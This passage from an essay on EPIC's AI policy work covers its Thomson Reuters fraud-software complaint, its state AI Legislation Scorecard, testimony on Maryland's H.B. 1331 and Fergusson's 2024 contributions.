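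EPIC has continued to press Thomson Reuters over a different use of the same data. In August 2026 it signed Public Citizen's *End the Sale of Commercial Surveillance Products Circumventing Fourth Amendment Protections* (2026), a letter asking the company to stop selling government agencies access to personal information they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The letter is about CLEAR and doesn't mention Fraud Detect.

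California has kept the software. In 2026, EDD's *Our Response to Fraud* still named Thomson Reuters among the companies that help the agency find fraud. It is unclear whether the four other states and D.C. still use the software.

In its *Fraud Tools Assessment*, signed in February 2025, EDD credits the Thomson Reuters tool with preventing 5,526 fraudulent unemployment claims in California from January to September 2024, worth about $19.3 million. EPIC's complaint left out this kind of benefit. But EDD's own check for multiple claims from one address stopped 31,115 claims in the same period, worth about $153.5 million. The assessment doesn't include the number of legitimate claims either method flagged by mistake, which is needed to tell whether the software has improved since 2020.

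EDD now seems to use some flags more carefully. In its disability insurance programme, staff review the people and medical providers that the software flags before deciding whether to act. They reviewed 5,149 cases in those nine months, and nearly two thirds involved medical providers. Yet more than four years after it began using the tool, EDD was still working out the limits of what Thomson Reuters had told it about the algorithms.

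## Work on AI legislation and later public statements

EPIC's FTC complaints relied on consumer protection law that wasn't written with AI in mind. EPIC also wanted legislatures to write new rules, and on 25 June 2024 it released its *AI Legislation Scorecard* (EPIC, 2024), a guide to judging AI bills. Legislators in at least 40 states had introduced hundreds of such bills that session. Kara Williams wrote the scorecard, and Fergusson, still a fellow, was one of five contributors. EPIC doesn't identify the parts he worked on.

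Some of it resembles Fergusson's earlier work. Williams would have laws define AI by its function, so that they cover simple automated processes as well as sophisticated models. Fergusson's 2023 study has a similar definition. Companies could withhold trade secrets from the public, but not information they merely call "proprietary" or "confidential". Illinois used those words when it withheld documents about Fraud Detect. Others at EPIC shared these views, so the resemblance doesn't show that Fergusson wrote those passages.

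### What the scorecard grades

The scorecard sets out what a strong bill should contain under ten headings: definitions, baseline requirements, algorithmic discrimination, banned uses, data minimisation, transparency and accountability, data security, unfair practices, individual rights, and enforcement. Two items count as a "bonus" of unstated size, including extra damages for intentional or repeated violations. The scorecard has no points, weights or passing mark, so two people could easily apply it to the same bill and disagree about the overall result. EPIC offered to grade bills on request, but the scorecard's web page shows no graded bills.

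Most of the duties concern "consequential" uses of AI, such as those that affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. For example, if a landlord wanted to use software to screen tenants, the developer would first have to give the landlord test results showing that it works for that purpose and doesn't discriminate. The landlord would have to tell applicants about the software early enough for them to choose a human decision instead. Rejected applicants would get an explanation detailed enough to reveal any wrong information, and could correct it and ask for a human review. The landlord would also need an independent audit at least once a year. If an assessment found signs of bias, the landlord would have to stop using the software until someone fixed the problem.

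Without weights for the scorecard, EPIC's requests to legislators are the best guide to its priorities. EPIC reported that Williams briefed state lawmakers in January 2025 and urged them to prohibit algorithmic discrimination, write broad definitions without loopholes, and include strong enforcement with a private right of action. EPIC's announcement of the scorecard also emphasised data minimisation, which limits companies to the personal data they need for a particular product or service.

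Some bills impose only a duty of care, which requires a company to take reasonable steps to avoid discriminating. The scorecard treats this as insufficient because a company could take those steps, still discriminate, and escape liability. Colorado's 2024 AI law, the best-known of its kind, imposed only a duty of care. A developer that complied with specified provisions was presumed to have used reasonable care, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill summary (2024).

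### Scoring a Maryland bill

Maryland's H.B. 1331, a 2025 bill on AI in important decisions about people, shows how the scorecard works in practice. EPIC (2025) supported it, and Williams testified before a committee of the state's House. The written testimony, EPIC's *(Maryland) H.B. 1331*, signed by Williams and deputy director Caitriona Fitzgerald, covers five of the ten headings in enough detail to judge the bill as introduced:

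| Heading | What the bill did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Covered decisions on jobs, housing and health care, but not insurance or government benefits | Partly met |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Gave companies a presumption against liability if they followed the bill's other rules | Not met |
| Transparency and accountability | Required disclosures, but let developers withhold anything they thought a "security risk" | Partly met |
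| Individual rights | Let people correct their data and appeal, but gave no explicit right to an explanation | Partly met |
| Enforcement | Relied on the attorney general and did not let harmed consumers sue | Partly met |

A company could refuse an appeal it considered against the person's best interests, which weakened the right to appeal. EPIC wanted that exception removed, since someone who thinks an appeal would hurt them can choose not to file one.

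The bill didn't fully meet any of the five, yet EPIC supported it and asked for amendments. Williams describes the scorecard's provisions as minimum standards, but EPIC used them more as a list of improvements to request. For the people Fergusson had studied, the most important gap was government benefits. Unless legislators added these, as EPIC asked, the bill would not have covered decisions about SNAP or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

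Fergusson did not sign the Maryland testimony. Williams also testified for EPIC in support of a similar Maryland bill that February (EPIC, 2025) and the New York AI Act the following January (EPIC, 2026). The one known exception among EPIC's state witnesses is Calli Schroeder, who testified in March 2026 on a Colorado bill about using personal data to set prices and wages (EPIC, *Posts by Calli Schroeder*). This testimony shows EPIC's position, not necessarily Fergusson's.

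### Would the duties burden ordinary uses of AI?

Business groups and their allies object that rules like these cost too much. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, argued in *TPA Testifies Against Proposed AI Regulation in Washington State* (2026) that Washington's HB 2157 would impose significant reporting requirements on businesses while seldom protecting consumers.

Williams answered this kind of objection a few weeks later, in EPIC's *Washington state lawmakers to consider controversial automated decision-making bill* (2026). She said the Washington bill would reach only "a small fraction of AI use cases", because it applied only when AI was a substantial factor in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing or health care. Companies covered by the bill would have to tell people they were using AI, assess the system's impact and run a risk management programme. She called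 these requirements basic safeguards for systems that are often biased and inaccurate.

That is a good answer for software like spam filters and writing assistants, but much depends on what counts as a "substantial factor". Williams described it as a "main factor". EPIC had proposed a much broader definition in Maryland, covering any AI output used as even a "partial basis" for a decision. If a manager glanced at an automated ranking before hiring someone, the ranking could meet EPIC's definition but not Williams's.

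The scorecard also goes well beyond the Washington bill as Williams described it. It would require companies to disclose AI-generated content and, unless fair use applies, to get creators' consent and pay them before training on their work. It would also bar consequential uses of systems that nobody can explain. Since it covers even simple algorithms, a small employer with a basic scoring formula could need an independent audit every year. The objection is therefore stronger against the scorecard than against the Washington bill. A legislature could reduce the cost by matching the audit to the size of the risk while still requiring notices and corrections.

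### Who should be able to sue?

The scorecard calls for a private right of action. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance objected to the one in Washington's bill, arguing that it would expose businesses to "intolerable" liability and enrich trial lawyers, who could extract money by threatening to sue. StateScoop's *New AI scorecard can assess strength of state, federal legislation* noted that pro-business interests usually oppose private rights of action, and that Vermont's governor had just vetoed a strong data privacy bill over its likely effect on relations with business.

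EPIC replied in its Maryland testimony that all 50 states already let consumers sue under their laws against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. H.B. 1331 would have treated AI companies more leniently than other businesses. EPIC also argued that companies would gamble on not getting caught if only an overworked attorney general could enforce the law, and that private suits would save the state money.

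EPIC's experience supports the point about enforcement, since it couldn't make the FTC act on the Thomson Reuters complaint. Fergusson had reached the same conclusion as EPIC by 2023, when he recommended a private right of action in his study of state contracts.

But EPIC's reply doesn't fully answer the worry about needless lawsuits. The scorecard also calls for statutory damages, which are sums set by law that people can win without proving how much they lost. These make it worthwhile to sue over small harms and give companies a reason to settle weak claims. Neither EPIC nor the alliance offered figures on how many existing consumer suits are baseless. Letting people sue only for losses they can prove would answer part of the objection, though it would leave out many people with real harms that are hard to price.

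### How state bills have fared

Laws of this kind have made little progress. Colorado passed the first in 2024, but EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that legislators voted in May 2026 to repeal much of it before it took effect. They removed the duty of care on discrimination, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. The remaining law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires that people be told about automated decisions, and gives them limited rights to correct data and get a human review. Many industries are exempt, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The AI company xAI had sued over the original law, and the Justice Department moved to join the lawsuit. The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws more generally. Virginia's legislature passed a bill in February 2025 that EPIC considered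 full of loopholes, and the governor vetoed it the next month. States have had more success with other kinds of AI law. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) lists California's SB 53 and a New York act among those signed. Both concern developers of the most advanced models rather than decisions about individuals.

### Fergusson's other work in 2024

Most of Fergusson's other known contributions to EPIC's policy work that year date from his fellowship. On 31 January 2024, EPIC and two other non-profits, the National Health Law Program and Upturn, asked the FTC to investigate Deloitte. National Health Law Program's *FTC Complaint* (2024) summarises the allegation that Deloitte's software in Texas made inaccurate and unreliable decisions about who qualified for Medicaid. In EPIC's announcement, Fergusson said Deloitte had put hundreds of thousands of Texans in jeopardy,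 and called for better testing and oversight. The three groups sent the FTC more evidence that October, around the time he became counsel, but it is unknown whether he worked on that submission.

EPIC also used Fergusson's 2023 study in its work on federal procurement. In April 2024, EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, cited it in joint comments to the White House budget office on how the government should buy AI. When the office issued guidance later that year, EPIC cited the study again to explain why testing and performance standards should be part of procurement. These citations don't show that the study changed the guidance.

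In May 2024 Fergusson was one of four contributors to *Generating Harms*, a report on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video (Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues, 2024). *Generating Harms* covers elections, privacy, declining data quality, content licensing and possible remedies. It argues that generative AI makes familiar problems much worse because it can quickly produce convincing falsehoods in large numbers. One example was a set of automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters, days before the primary, to skip it.

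On privacy, they objected to developers collecting whatever data they can find online. A parent who posts a family photo doesn't expect a company they have never dealt with to train a model on it. They proposed that companies collect only the data they need and use it only for the purpose for which they collected it. The scorecard made a similar proposal a month later.

The election proposals are less convincing. One would make it illegal to generate deliberate falsehoods about elections, candidates or parties. In the United States, such a broad ban would face serious free speech challenges, which the chapter doesn't discuss.

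The report doesn't credit its chapters to individual contributors. Fergusson had spoken publicly about both privacy and election propaganda that spring, so he could have worked on either subject. He may also have contributed to the first *Generating Harms* report, which EPIC published in May 2023, when he was very probably already a fellow. EPIC (2024) attached both reports to its June 2024 comments to NIST on the agency's draft guidance on generative AI.

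Very little public work identifies Fergusson as counsel. The only dated example is the BenCon panel in September 2024. No later testimony, regulatory comment or EPIC article under his name is known.

In a December 2024 social media post, Fergusson argued in his own name that policymakers treat innovation as the goal and helping people as secondary. His post was blunter than EPIC's statements to legislators. In Maryland three months later, EPIC assured the committee that H.B. 1331 would protect residents while letting AI innovation continue.
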